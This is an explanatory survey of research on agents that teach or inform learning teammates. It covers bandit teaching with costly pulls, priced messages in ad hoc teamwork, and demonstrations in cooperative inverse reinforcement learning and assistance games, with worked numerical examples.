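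With R rounds to go, each agent can pull Arm1 up to R times, so n₁ and m₁ can each take about 2R values. Only the learner pulls Arm2, so n₂ and m₂ can each take about R values. Together with the R possible numbers of rounds left, this gives at most about 4R⁵ states. Doubling the number of rounds may multiply the work by 32, which is manageable for short games. Extra arms are a bigger problem because the work grows as R to the power 2z + 1 when the learner has z arms. With ten arms, the exponent is 21.

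The algorithm extends to payoffs with any finite number of possible values, such as a number of cans. With Gaussian payoffs, each pull has infinitely many possible results, and Stone and Kraus have no exact method for more than one round. They estimate the totals by simulation, which takes more computation with each additional round because every simulated result requires a new estimate of what to do next. One can also approximate the Gaussian distribution with a finite list of payoffs and run the exact algorithm on that list.

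Stone and Kraus use the algorithm to show how sensitive the best choice is to the learner's record. With four rounds left in the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16 example, the informed agent should teach if Arm1 has succeeded in two of six pulls but not if it has succeeded in one of three, although the observed average is the same.

This choice barely affects the total reward. The totals for teaching and not teaching are 2.890 and 2.891 with the shorter record, and 2.890 and 2.886 with the longer one. The contrast also comes from an inconsistency in the published pseudocode, which usually sends a learner with tied arms to Arm2 but sends it to Arm1 if a successful teaching pull brings Arm1 exactly level. If ties always went to Arm2, it would be better to start by teaching with either record. The general point still holds, since a single result moves a short record more than a long one, but this pair of records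 is weak evidence for it.

Teaching is the wrong choice in most of the states the algorithm computes. With the same success rates, one success in one pull for each arm, and 15 rounds left, there are 81,600 states. The informed agent should pull Arm* in 80,300 of them, or 98%. Stone and Kraus report that this share generally seems to be at least 90%, even when the right first move is to teach.

These percentages weight every reachable state equally, however unlikely, and include the states in which the learner already prefers Arm1, where teaching can never help. So they do not give the probability that a teaching pull will be useful in an actual game, and a game may need only one such pull.

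### Three rules of thumb

Because the Gaussian problem has no exact solution beyond one round, Stone and Kraus test three simple rules:

1. Never teach.
2. Teach whenever the learner is about to choose Arm2.
3. Teach whenever it would pay if this were the last round.

For each test, they drew the two true averages at random between 0 and 10 and the standard deviations between 0 and 1, and gave the learner one result from each arm. They kept only cases in which the learner wrongly preferred Arm2. That left six possible orderings of the true and observed averages, and they drew five sets of arms for each. They ran each rule with nine horizons, from 2 to 500 rounds, and averaged ten games each time.

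Each of the three rules did better than the other two in some circumstances. Stone and Kraus do not report how large the differences were or which rule did best at which horizons, so the test does not show how much an informed agent would lose by adopting one of them.

The earlier examples show how each rule can fail. Never teaching loses a lot of reward when the learner would otherwise stay on Arm2 for a long time. Teaching at every opportunity wastes reward when the learner is about to correct itself. The third rule can lead the informed agent to teach too little or too much. With two rounds left, an agent following it would skip a worthwhile lesson in the Gaussian example with averages of 10, 9 and 7, and would teach one that isn't worthwhile in the Gaussian example with averages of 2.025, 2 and 1. The second error would be impossible if extra rounds could only make teaching more attractive.

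### Play without a known end

The dynamic programme needs a known last round to start from. In Barrett and Stone's version of the beach story, the designers are building a replacement for the old robot but do not know when it will be ready, so the game has no fixed end. A reward k rounds in the future is worth γᵏ times the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

One can read γ as the probability that the game continues after each round. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is then 1/(1 − γ), so a higher γ corresponds to a longer horizon. The expected number is ten when γ = 0.9 and two when γ = 0.5.

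Barrett and Stone show that with more than three arms, teaching can still be worthwhile and both rules about which arms never to pull still hold. They only conjecture that teaching with the second-best arm can still be worthwhile while the learner prefers the best one.

The proofs have to change because there is no last round to drop. The patient informed agent still pulls Arm* twice before copying the early plan. It now copies the whole plan, but the delay makes each later reward worth less.

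Suppose that the learner is about to pull arm i and would pull arm j after seeing the result. Let V be the expected value of continuing optimally from that point. The two plans are worth:

Early plan: μᵢ + μⱼ + γV

Patient plan: μ* + μᵢ + γ(μ* + μⱼ) + γ²V

The delay costs γ(1 − γ)V. The two agents can never earn more than μ* + μ₁ per round on average, so V is at most (μ* + μ₁)/(1 − γ), and the delay costs at most γ(μ* + μ₁). Subtracting the first plan from the second then shows that the patient plan is ahead by at least

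μ* − [(1 − γ)μⱼ + γμ₁].

The bracketed term is a weighted average of the mean rewards of two arms that the learner can reach, so it cannot exceed μ₁. The patient plan is therefore better by at least μ* − μ₁, the same margin as in the finite game.

For the worst arm, the finite proof compares the two plans' total pulls at the end. Barrett and Stone instead compare the plans at every point in time. At each point, the plan that starts with Arm* has pulled Arm* more times, and Arm2 no more times, than the plan that starts with Arm2. It therefore gets its best rewards earlier and its worst ones later, which is an advantage when later rewards count for less.

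To show that teaching can pay, Barrett and Stone return to the arms with averages of 10, 9 and 5, and assume the worst about what happens after a lesson. From the second round on, both agents pull Arm2 forever and earn 10 a round. If the informed agent does not teach, they assume the best, with both agents earning the maximum of 19 a round from then on. Teaching is certainly better if it wins even this unfair comparison:

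14 + 4η + 10γ/(1 − γ) > 15 + 19γ/(1 − γ).

With η = 0.6 and γ = 0.05, teaching is worth at least 16.92 and not teaching at most 16, so teaching can be the better choice in endless play. But γ = 0.05 means a 95% chance that the game ends after the current round, which makes the example close to the one-round problem. If η is only slightly above 1/2, these bounds only guarantee that teaching is better for γ up to 0.1. Even if the lesson were certain to work, the guarantee would require γ below 0.25.

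Above these limits, the comparison does not determine whether teaching is better or worse. In this example, the learner might well correct itself, because an average result of 5 from its next pull of Arm2 would lower that arm's record from 7 to 6, level with Arm1's. Barrett and Stone do not compare different values of γ, so their paper does not show whether a longer expected game makes teaching more or less attractive. One could estimate this with the dynamic programme by multiplying the stored values by γ at each step and stopping after enough rounds. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rounds after the fiftieth carry about 0.5% of the total weight.

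## Paying to send a teammate a message

The old beach robot understands no messages, so the new one can correct the old one's record only by pulling a worse arm. *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014), first presented at a workshop in 2013, studies learners that do understand messages, but each message reduces the reward. In its example, robots carrying supplies after a disaster repeatedly choose among a few routes that differ in speed and safety. Telling the others about a route takes time. One robot is a newcomer that may know the routes better than the others but does not know how they choose.

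In the formal model, the newcomer is the informed agent (the paper's "ad hoc agent") and its n teammates are the learners. Every agent can pull either of two arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. In each round, the agents first send any messages they want, then all pull an arm at the same time. They try to maximise the sum of their payoffs minus the cost of their messages.

The informed agent sees every payoff. The learners pool their own results, but they see the informed agent's results only if it sends them.

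### What the messages convey

The model allows three types of message, and an agent can send one of each type per round:

| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| obs | The last arm the agent pulled and its payoff |
| meanᵢ | The agent's observed average for arm i and its number of pulls of that arm |
| suggestᵢ | A suggestion that the teammates pull arm i |

The first message contains one raw result. The second summarises all the agent's own results from one arm, and the learners use the number of pulls to decide how much weight to give the average. If they already have some of those results from earlier messages, the summary replaces them, so no result counts twice. A suggestion is an instruction and contains no data.

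In most versions of the problem, the informed agent knows the true average of each arm but cannot state it in a message. Suppose it knows that a route succeeds 60% of the time, but its own two trips both failed. An accurate summary of those trips would discourage the learners from taking the route. The agent can only suggest the route or wait until it has better results to report.

The informed agent has an advantage over the new beach robot because it can hide a disappointing result from its learner. When one more success would make greedy learners switch to the better route, the agent can take that route and report the result only if it is a success.

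The informed agent also earns the most by pulling the arm it wants the learners to pull, so it can often collect useful results without giving up any reward. Barrett and colleagues still let it consider pulling the worse arm, because the results change what it can report. It might, for example, pull that arm to gather evidence of how bad it is, in which case it would give up reward on the pull and more to send the message.

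### When a message is worth its price

An informed agent should send a message if doing so raises the expected total reward by more than the message costs. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) used this rule for agents that have to agree on when a joint task starts and ends. Those agents also consider how likely their teammates are to know the message's content already.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A learner keeps pulling an arm with an average reward of 0.4, while the other arm averages 0.6. For a cost of c, the informed agent can suggest the better arm. The learner has k pulls left and follows the suggestion with probability q on each of them. If it would otherwise stay with the worse arm, the suggestion pays when

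0.2 × k × q > c.

With q = 1/2 and ten pulls left, the expected gain from a suggestion is 1, so it is worth sending at a cost of 0.5. With three pulls left, the expected gain is only 0.3, so the informed agent should not send it. But a message goes to the whole team, and its cost doesn't depend on the number of learners. If seven learners were all making the same mistake, the expected gain with three pulls left would be 2.1, and the suggestion would be worth sending.

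As with teaching pulls, the gain is smaller if the learner would soon correct itself. If it would switch after three more pulls anyway, the gain is 0.3 no matter how long the game lasts.

If the informed agent does not know q, it can use its average estimate of q, since the expected gain is proportional to q. Sending a suggestion also shows the agent whether the learners follow suggestions, which helps it decide whether to send a report of its results instead.

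In other models, communicating uses up a turn. In *Coordinated Versus Decentralized Exploration In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), each agent either pulls an arm or broadcasts its previous reward, so an agent that sends a message gives up the reward it would have earned from a pull. In the example, an agent that would have pulled the better arm gives up 0.6. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) study an agent that can ask a teammate about its goal, which uses up a turn for both of them. They call the bandit setting "very restrictive" because each task consists of a single choice of arm, whereas their agents have to plan sequences of actions.

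### Working out how the learners choose

Barrett and colleagues' informed agent assumes that the learners follow one of two rules. They may be ε-greedy, like the learner in Stone and Kraus's test, and choose at random with probability ε. Or they may use an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which favours arms with few pulls. If an arm has succeeded s times in p pulls, and the record contains N pulls in total, its score under the UCB rule is

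s/p + b·√(ln N / p).

The learners pull the arm with the highest score. The number b controls how large a bonus a rarely tried arm receives.

The learners' pulls can therefore reveal which rule they follow. Suppose arm A has succeeded four times in ten pulls and arm B once in three. A greedy learner pulls A. A UCB learner with b = 1 scores A at 0.91 and B at 1.26, so it pulls B, as does any UCB learner with b above about 0.16. If the informed agent sees a learner pull A, it can conclude that the learner is either ε-greedy or a UCB learner with b no higher than about 0.16. A pull of B is more ambiguous, since an ε-greedy learner might have chosen it at random.

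Greedy and UCB learners can respond differently to the same message. Suppose the informed agent reports that it has pulled B three times and succeeded twice. B's record rises to three successes in six pulls, and a greedy learner switches to it. For the UCB learner with b = 1, B's score falls to 1.18, because the extra pulls reduce its bonus by more than they raise its average. This learner was already going to pull B and still does, so the informed agent would have paid for a message that didn't change the learner's choice.

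When the informed agent does not know the arms' average payoffs either, it can learn about a learner from the arm that learner chooses, and about the arm from the payoff. It has to balance exploring the arms, exploring its teammates' behaviour and using what it already knows.

The learners take messages literally. They add reported results to their records and, in the experiments, follow the informed agent's latest suggestion with a fixed probability. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists teammates that learn during the interaction as an open problem, because an agent must then consider how they are adapting to it.

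### Which versions have a fast solution

Barrett and colleagues prove that four versions of the two-arm problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds R and the number of learners n.

| What the informed agent knows about the learners | Does it know the arms' averages? | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact rule, which may include random choices | Yes | Exact |
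| They follow one of a few known rules without randomness | Yes | Exact |
| They are ε-greedy or UCB learners, with unknown ε or b | Yes | Near-optimal |
| They are ε-greedy or UCB learners, with unknown ε or b | No | Near-optimal |

The proofs depend on the learners pooling their results. If each learner had different information, the problem could become exponentially hard. With pooling, the informed agent only has to track each arm's successes and pulls in the learners' results, its own results, and the results it has reported. Adding the round, the phase and the latest suggestion gives at most 6n⁴R¹³ states. Dynamic programming, which Stone and Kraus also use, then solves the first version exactly.

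In the second version, the paper's two candidate rules are greedy and UCB with b = 1. Both are deterministic, so a single pull that doesn't match a rule eliminates it. The informed agent therefore has only three possible beliefs (both rules are possible, only greedy is, or only UCB is), which triples the number of states.

The third version is harder because ε and b can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Barrett and colleagues show that every possible belief is close to one on a finite list, and that the length of the list grows only polynomially. Hsu, Lee and Rong had already proved that such a list can be used to find a nearly optimal plan.

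The list stays manageable because a few numbers describe each belief. One is the probability that the learners are ε-greedy. Two more are the lowest and highest values of b that fit their choices so far. For ε, the paper uses the numbers of greedy and random pulls. The informed agent cannot tell a random pull of the best-looking arm from a greedy one, so its belief about ε does not have quite the form that the paper gives, but two counts still determine it. In the fourth version, counts of successes and failures also describe what the informed agent believes about each arm.

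The polynomial bound, 6n⁴R¹³, is too large to guarantee that the calculation is practical. For seven learners and ten rounds, it is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, and doubling the number of rounds multiplies it by 8,192.

For the experiments, Barrett and colleagues therefore use an approximate planner, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP). It keeps a sample of guesses about the learners, such as "ε-greedy with ε = 0.3, follows half of all suggestions", and updates the sample as they act. Before each decision, it simulates many continuations to the end of the game, favouring the actions that have earned the most in earlier simulations. With limited computing time, it may miss the best plan. It also has to estimate how often learners follow suggestions, an unknown that the proof for the third version does not cover.

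### Choosing messages compared with fixed rules

The standard experiment has seven learners, three arms and ten rounds. In each of 100 trials, Barrett and colleagues drew the arms' success rates and the learners' ε or b at random between 0 and 1. They also drew a price for each type of message, up to 0.75 for a suggestion, 1.5 for a single result and 2.25 for a summary. A summary could cost more than two successful pulls earn. All the agents knew the prices.

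The informed agent knew the arms' average rewards but not the learners' rule. Barrett and colleagues compared the planner with two simpler informed agents that always pulled the best arm. One never sent a message, and the other reported its last result every round. They scored each team by its reward as a fraction of what it would have earned if everyone had always pulled the best arm.

The planner did significantly better than both, whether the learners used ε-greedy or UCB. Its advantage shrank as the maximum prices rose, and it stopped sending messages when they became too expensive. In these games, the planner did about as well when it had to infer which rule the learners followed as when it was told.

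Neither of the simpler agents takes prices into account, and the second pays to report the best arm's failures as well as its successes. The comparison therefore shows that choosing when to communicate is better than always or never communicating, but not how much of the benefit would come from a simple selective rule, such as sending one suggestion at the start if the price is low enough.

### Learners that do not fit the model

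Barrett and colleagues also tested the planner with teams of agents that students had designed for a course assignment, without a newcomer in mind. These agents used the same three types of message but did not always share their results, and they followed various rules. The researchers chose not to study these rules, to avoid tailoring the informed agent to them. The planner still modeled its teammates as ε-greedy or UCB learners that shared all their results. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees do not apply to such teams.

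In ordinary games, the teams of learners quickly found the best arm by themselves, and all the informed agents did about equally well. The researchers made the problem harder by lowering the best arm's success rate for the learners during the first five rounds. Neither the learners nor the informed agent knew about this change, but the informed agent knew the arm's true average and could use it to steer the learners back to the arm after its poor early results.

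The planner generally coped well in these games despite its incorrect model. Barrett and colleagues varied one condition at a time:

- Higher message prices made staying silent closer to the best policy. The silent agent's team also scored lower as prices rose, because the students' agents paid for their own messages.
- Longer games, of up to 50 rounds, made communication more useful, because the learners had more time to benefit from better information.
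- More arms, up to ten, made it less useful, because it was harder to get the learners to choose the best one.
- More learners, up to nine, had two opposite effects. Their own messages were more likely to outweigh the informed agent's, but persuading them brought a larger gain.

The result for longer games fits the simple rule that a message is worth more when more pulls remain. However, these learners started with misleading evidence, so the informed agent's correction was unusually valuable. The ordinary games show that even an agent that knows the true averages can help little if the learners soon find the best arm anyway.

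### Informing without knowing the averages

In the last experiment, the informed agent did not know the arms' averages. It still saw everyone's payoffs, so its only advantage over learners that pooled their results was that it also had its own results. To encourage sharing, the researchers lowered the maximum prices to 0.04 for a suggestion, 0.08 for a single result and 0.12 for a summary.

The two simpler agents could no longer just pull the best arm, so they pulled the one with the best record and explored at random 10% of the time. Barrett and colleagues added a third comparison, an agent that behaved like another member of the team but could see all the results. They report that the planner did better by communicating with ε-greedy learners, UCB learners and the student teams. But the planner also chose its own pulls differently from the simpler agents, so some of its advantage may have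 come from better exploration rather than its messages.

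## Demonstrations chosen to reveal a reward function

Barrett and colleagues' learners see the rewards from their own pulls, so with enough rounds they can find the best arm without help. In an assistance game, the learner does not see the rewards and has to infer which actions are good from what the informed agent does. The informed agent can choose its actions to make this inference easier.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the game as a model of a robot (the learner) that serves a person (the informed agent). The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they pursue their reward efficiently. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would seek coffee for itself in the morning because its owner does. In the paper's game, the robot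 instead has the fixed aim of maximising its owner's reward. The owner can also take the robot's ignorance into account, since making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

### A hidden reward parameter

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the informed agent sees θ, which plays the same role as the mushroom values w. In each turn, both players act, observe each other's action and earn the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the informed agent's action and aᴿ is the learner's. As in the beach problem, there is no separate reward for teaching.

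To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before the informed agent sees θ. In each turn, the coordinator gives the learner an action and the informed agent a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4, otherwise make paperclips". Like the learner, the coordinator does not know θ, but because it knows the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about θ when the informed agent acts. The learner can make the same update.

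This turns the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for one player who cannot see the whole state. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values, where |S| and |Θ| are the numbers of world states and values of θ. In a general team problem, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player had privately observed. Here θ is the only private information, so the players can choose optimally from the current state and the learner's belief about θ, without tracking how that belief arose.

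### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with two players who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The informed agent goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The learner watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

The value of the learner's output is linear in θ, so the learner needs only m, its average estimate of θ, to decide what to make. It expects 90(1 − m) from staples, 90m from paperclips and 50 from making both. Making both is therefore best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

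Suppose the learner assumes that the informed agent earns as much as it can on its own turn. Such an agent makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when θ is above 1/2. It makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three options earn 1. If the learner sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/2, estimates it at 1/4 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

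An informed agent that anticipates these replies faces the following totals:

| Informed agent makes | Earned at once | Learner then makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these thresholds, the informed agent should make one of each, although this earns less immediate reward than the best alternative unless θ = 1/2.

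At θ = 0.49, for example, the informed agent earns 1 by making one of each, instead of 1.02 by making two staples. The learner then makes 50 of each, worth 50, whereas two staples would have led it to make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. The total is therefore 51 instead of 46.92.

A pragmatic learner would realise that the informed agent is using these thresholds. On seeing one of each, it would infer that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554 rather than exactly at 1/2. Its average estimate would still be 1/2, so it would still make 50 of each. Its other two replies would not change either, so each player's policy is the best response to the other's.

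The informed agent's choice matters a lot near θ = 1/2 but little on average, because only 11% of the possible values of θ lie between the thresholds. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earn 69 if the informed agent maximises its immediate reward and about 69.27 if it uses the thresholds. If the learner knew θ, the average would be 69.28, so a single well-chosen action gives the learner nearly all the information it can use.

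### Letting the learner repeat its stage

In the paper's example, the learner acts once. If it instead repeats its choice n times, the informed agent compares (2 + 90n)(1 − θ) for staples, 1 + 50n for both and (2 + 90n)θ for paperclips. It should then make one of each when

(1 + 40n)/(2 + 90n) < θ < (1 + 50n)/(2 + 90n).

| Repetitions (n) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
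| 1 | 0.4457 | 0.5543 |
| 2 | 0.4451 | 0.5549 |
| 10 | 0.4446 | 0.5554 |
| No limit | 4/9 = 0.4444… | 5/9 = 0.5555… |

With n = 0, nobody benefits from the information, and the band shrinks to the single point where making one of each loses nothing. As n grows, the informed agent's own two items matter less, and the thresholds approach 4/9 and 5/9, where a learner that knew θ would switch.

Almost all the widening happens at n = 1 because the learner produces so much more than the informed agent. If the learner could make only nine of one item or five of each per repetition, the lower threshold would fall more gradually, to 0.4545 after one repetition, 0.45 after two and 0.4468 after five.

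In the beach problem, an extra round could make teaching less worthwhile because the old robot might discover its own mistake. Here, the learner gets no new information while it works, so a wrong estimate reduces its reward by the same amount in every repetition, and a longer horizon always makes communicating more worthwhile.

### What an optimal demonstration leaves out

The informed agent in the paperclips example has three possible signals. If it always maximises its immediate reward, it uses one of them only when θ is exactly 1/2, which almost never happens. The learner then finds out only which item is worth more, but it also needs to know whether the difference is large enough to justify specialising.

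Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that larger problems have the same weakness, using a simulated robot on a grid. In the first half of the game, the informed agent steers the robot from the middle of the map while the learner observes. In the second half, the learner takes over from a random position. The reward of each square depends linearly on its closeness to several known points, with weights θ. In the paper's illustration, an informed agent that maximises its reward goes straight to the best area and stays there. The learner learns where that area is but little about the rest of the map. A more instructive route visits both high-reward areas and improves the learner's estimate of the whole map.

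To find instructive routes, the researchers use an approximate rule. The informed agent chooses the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the route, so the first term is the reward the route earns. φ_θ is the average sum the learner would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The second term penalises routes that would make the learner infer different weights, and η sets the size of the penalty.

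They tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with either three or ten features. The learner used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which did not account for the possibility that it was being taught. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, and the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). These statistics show that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. On the two measures of inferred rewards, the advantage was greater with three features than with ten, perhaps because three weights are easier to teach.

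Regret also depends on how closely the learner expects the informed agent to follow the optimal route. A learner that expects random movement learns nothing from any route, but if it expects perfection, many weights predict the same route, and the informed agent cannot show the learner which of them are correct. Regret was lowest when the learner expected the informed agent to be good but imperfect.

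Doing nothing is sometimes the best way for an informed agent to signal what it wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulate two cooks who can each prepare one unit of an ingredient per turn. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, while tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Only the informed agent knows which dish it wants. In the best joint plan, the learner starts with the meat while the informed agent prepares tomatoes if it wants soup and waits if it wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the learner can infer from it that the informed agent wants a sandwich, because an agent that wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

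In these simulations, the best joint plan always produced the right dish. When the informed agent acted as if it were alone and the learner interpreted its actions accordingly, the pair failed up to half the time.

### How people demonstrate when asked to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will demonstrate a task in the way that helps a robot learn fastest, instead of the way that earns the most reward. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people demonstrate differently when they are trying to teach.

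Their model has the same structure as the Rational Speech Acts chain, with a path j in place of the message. The literal observer assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, more or less efficiently, and infers the reward function R from the path. The teacher chooses paths according to

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α,

where α plays the role of β in that chain. This teacher cares only about what the observer will believe. Unlike the informed agent in an assistance game, it does not weigh the lesson against the reward it gives up.

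In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. One goal was in the lower right, and another was farther up. A person could reach the upper goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes earn the same reward, but someone heading for the lower goal would also move right. The model therefore predicts that a teacher will go up first.

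Half of the participants earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and the other half, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. Participants had three attempts at each of the two goals where the model predicts a difference. Teachers took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the lower right goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

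In the second experiment, with another 60 people, each of three tile colours either was safe or carried a penalty of two points. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were teaching visited a greater variety of safe colours and often moved back and forth between them. On average, the teachers returned to squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treated every path as an attempt to do the task, recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths.

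The two groups in the second experiment earned about the same number of points because safe detours carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people will make an extra effort to teach when asked, but not that they will give up reward to do so, as the person with θ = 0.49 should. Malik and colleagues found some signs of spontaneous teaching when people worked with a robot, but they describe their pilot study as very preliminary.

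### Agreeing on what an action means

A demonstration can mislead if the two players interpret it differently. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. The optimal policies in an assistance game presuppose this understanding, because an imaginary coordinator chooses both players' policies.

In the paperclips example, suppose the players used the opposite code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If staples are worth 1 and paperclips nothing, the informed agent makes two paperclips, the learner makes 90 staples and the total is 90. The natural code would give 92, but neither player can gain by switching to it alone. For example, if only the informed agent switches, it makes two staples, the learner makes 90 paperclips and the total is 2.

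Here the natural code at least earns more than the opposite one, but in the cooking example two codes can be equally good. The informed agent could prepare bread instead of waiting when it wants a sandwich, and if the learner expected this, the pair would still finish either dish in two turns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible to program both players to follow a joint policy when one is a person, and they leave the coordination problem to future work.

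One reply is that the players can start from what an informed agent would do alone and reason from there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compares this to choosing noon as a meeting time because it is the obvious choice. In the paper's example, two players have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the informed agent going first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

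A literal learner assumes that the informed agent is building alone. Someone building the wide shape would put the next block at the side, and someone building the tall shape would choose the side half the time. If the learner's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

b/[b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b).

This is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. With b = 1/4, for example, the probability rises only to 0.4, so the learner still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the informed agent puts its block on top instead, the learner becomes certain of the tall shape. An informed agent that wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it.

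A pragmatic learner reasons that an informed agent that wanted the tall shape could have avoided the ambiguity by starting on top, without giving up any reward. The learner therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if it assigns every goal its own actions and the agent gives up no reward by signalling. The paperclips example meets neither condition, because infinitely many values of θ share three actions and the agent gives up 0.02 of reward to signal at θ = 0.49.

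The reasoning that produces this convention can depend on very small differences in expected reward. The informed agent in the model first imagines a literal learner that sometimes chooses badly. If that learner has b = 0.01 and β = 1, the paper's formulas give an informed agent that wants the tall shape an expected reward of 1.76 for starting on top and 1.74 for starting at the side. A real person might not notice this difference. Once the learner follows the convention, the rewards are 2 and 0 respectively, so a person who knows the convention has good reason to follow it. But a person who doesn't know it and starts the tall shape at the side will get the wrong shape.

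Players can also develop a convention through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds, with a value of θ that may change each round. The learner sees the informed agent's action, responds and then sees the reward, as in a bandit problem. The informed agent uses past values of θ to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player, and follows its own. The learner learns by trial and error which response to each action gives the highest reward. The informed agent must rarely change its policy, or the learner could not keep up.

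With these algorithms, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the possible shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Halving it takes only about four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of the informed agent's actions into policies for the learner. In both cases, the learner has to see the rewards, which the original game does not allow.

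### Computing the policies

Even players who agree on a convention may be unable to compute the best policies. The imaginary coordinator chooses an action for the learner and a rule that gives the informed agent an action for every possible value of θ. If the paperclips example had ten possible values of θ, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, or 177,147 options when combined with the learner's three actions.

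Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules. Each plan for the learner already specifies how the learner will respond to each action of the informed agent, so the planner can calculate directly which of those actions is best for each value of θ. It then compares only the learner's own actions, three instead of 177,147, and the solution is still optimal. The method also works for an informed agent that sometimes makes mistakes, as long as its choices depend on the expected rewards in a known way.

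In the cooking problem with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe version in 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because each extra ingredient gives both players more actions and so multiplies the number of plans to compare.

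Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more than 63% of the best reward in every game. This limit applies to the hardest cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method is fast because it handles only games in which every goal has its own free signal.

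Another way to simplify the game is to assume a policy for the informed agent instead of solving for one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) argues that assistance games may assume people are better at game theory than they are. Its planner uses a fixed model of how people act and communicate, so it only has to solve for the learner's policy.

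*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a much larger problem. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the learner helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect change earns −1.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm performed poorly because it had to learn what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy rewards. Early in training, most of its guesses about blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare the learner's possible next actions.

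To model the person, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. A model that only imitated them built too slowly, while models that only maximised reward built too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The model they used combined imitation with planning. This simulated person took 245 actions on average when building alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, where the learner built about a quarter of the house.

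In a study with human participants, people needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a system that had learned to imitate such an assistant. The imitation system was a weak baseline because it was trained on only nine sessions with the human assistant. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it would remove the other extra blocks. It could infer the intended height from an ordinary repair, so the person did not have to plan the correction as a lesson.

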